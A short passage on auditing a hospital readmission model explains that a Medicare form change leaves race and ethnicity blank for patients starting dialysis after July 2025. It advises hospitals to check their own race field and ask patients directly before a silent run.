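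Hospitals can still ask their own patients about race and ethnicity after Medicare's change. But hospitals and researchers often link their records to federal data to fill gaps or follow patients elsewhere, and the federal form will lack these entries for patients who started dialysis after July 2025. An audit that drops patients of unknown race would disproportionately exclude recent kidney patients, who are among the most likely to be readmitted. Before starting the silent run, hospitals that plan to audit a model should check how complete their own race field is and ask patients directly where it is blank.
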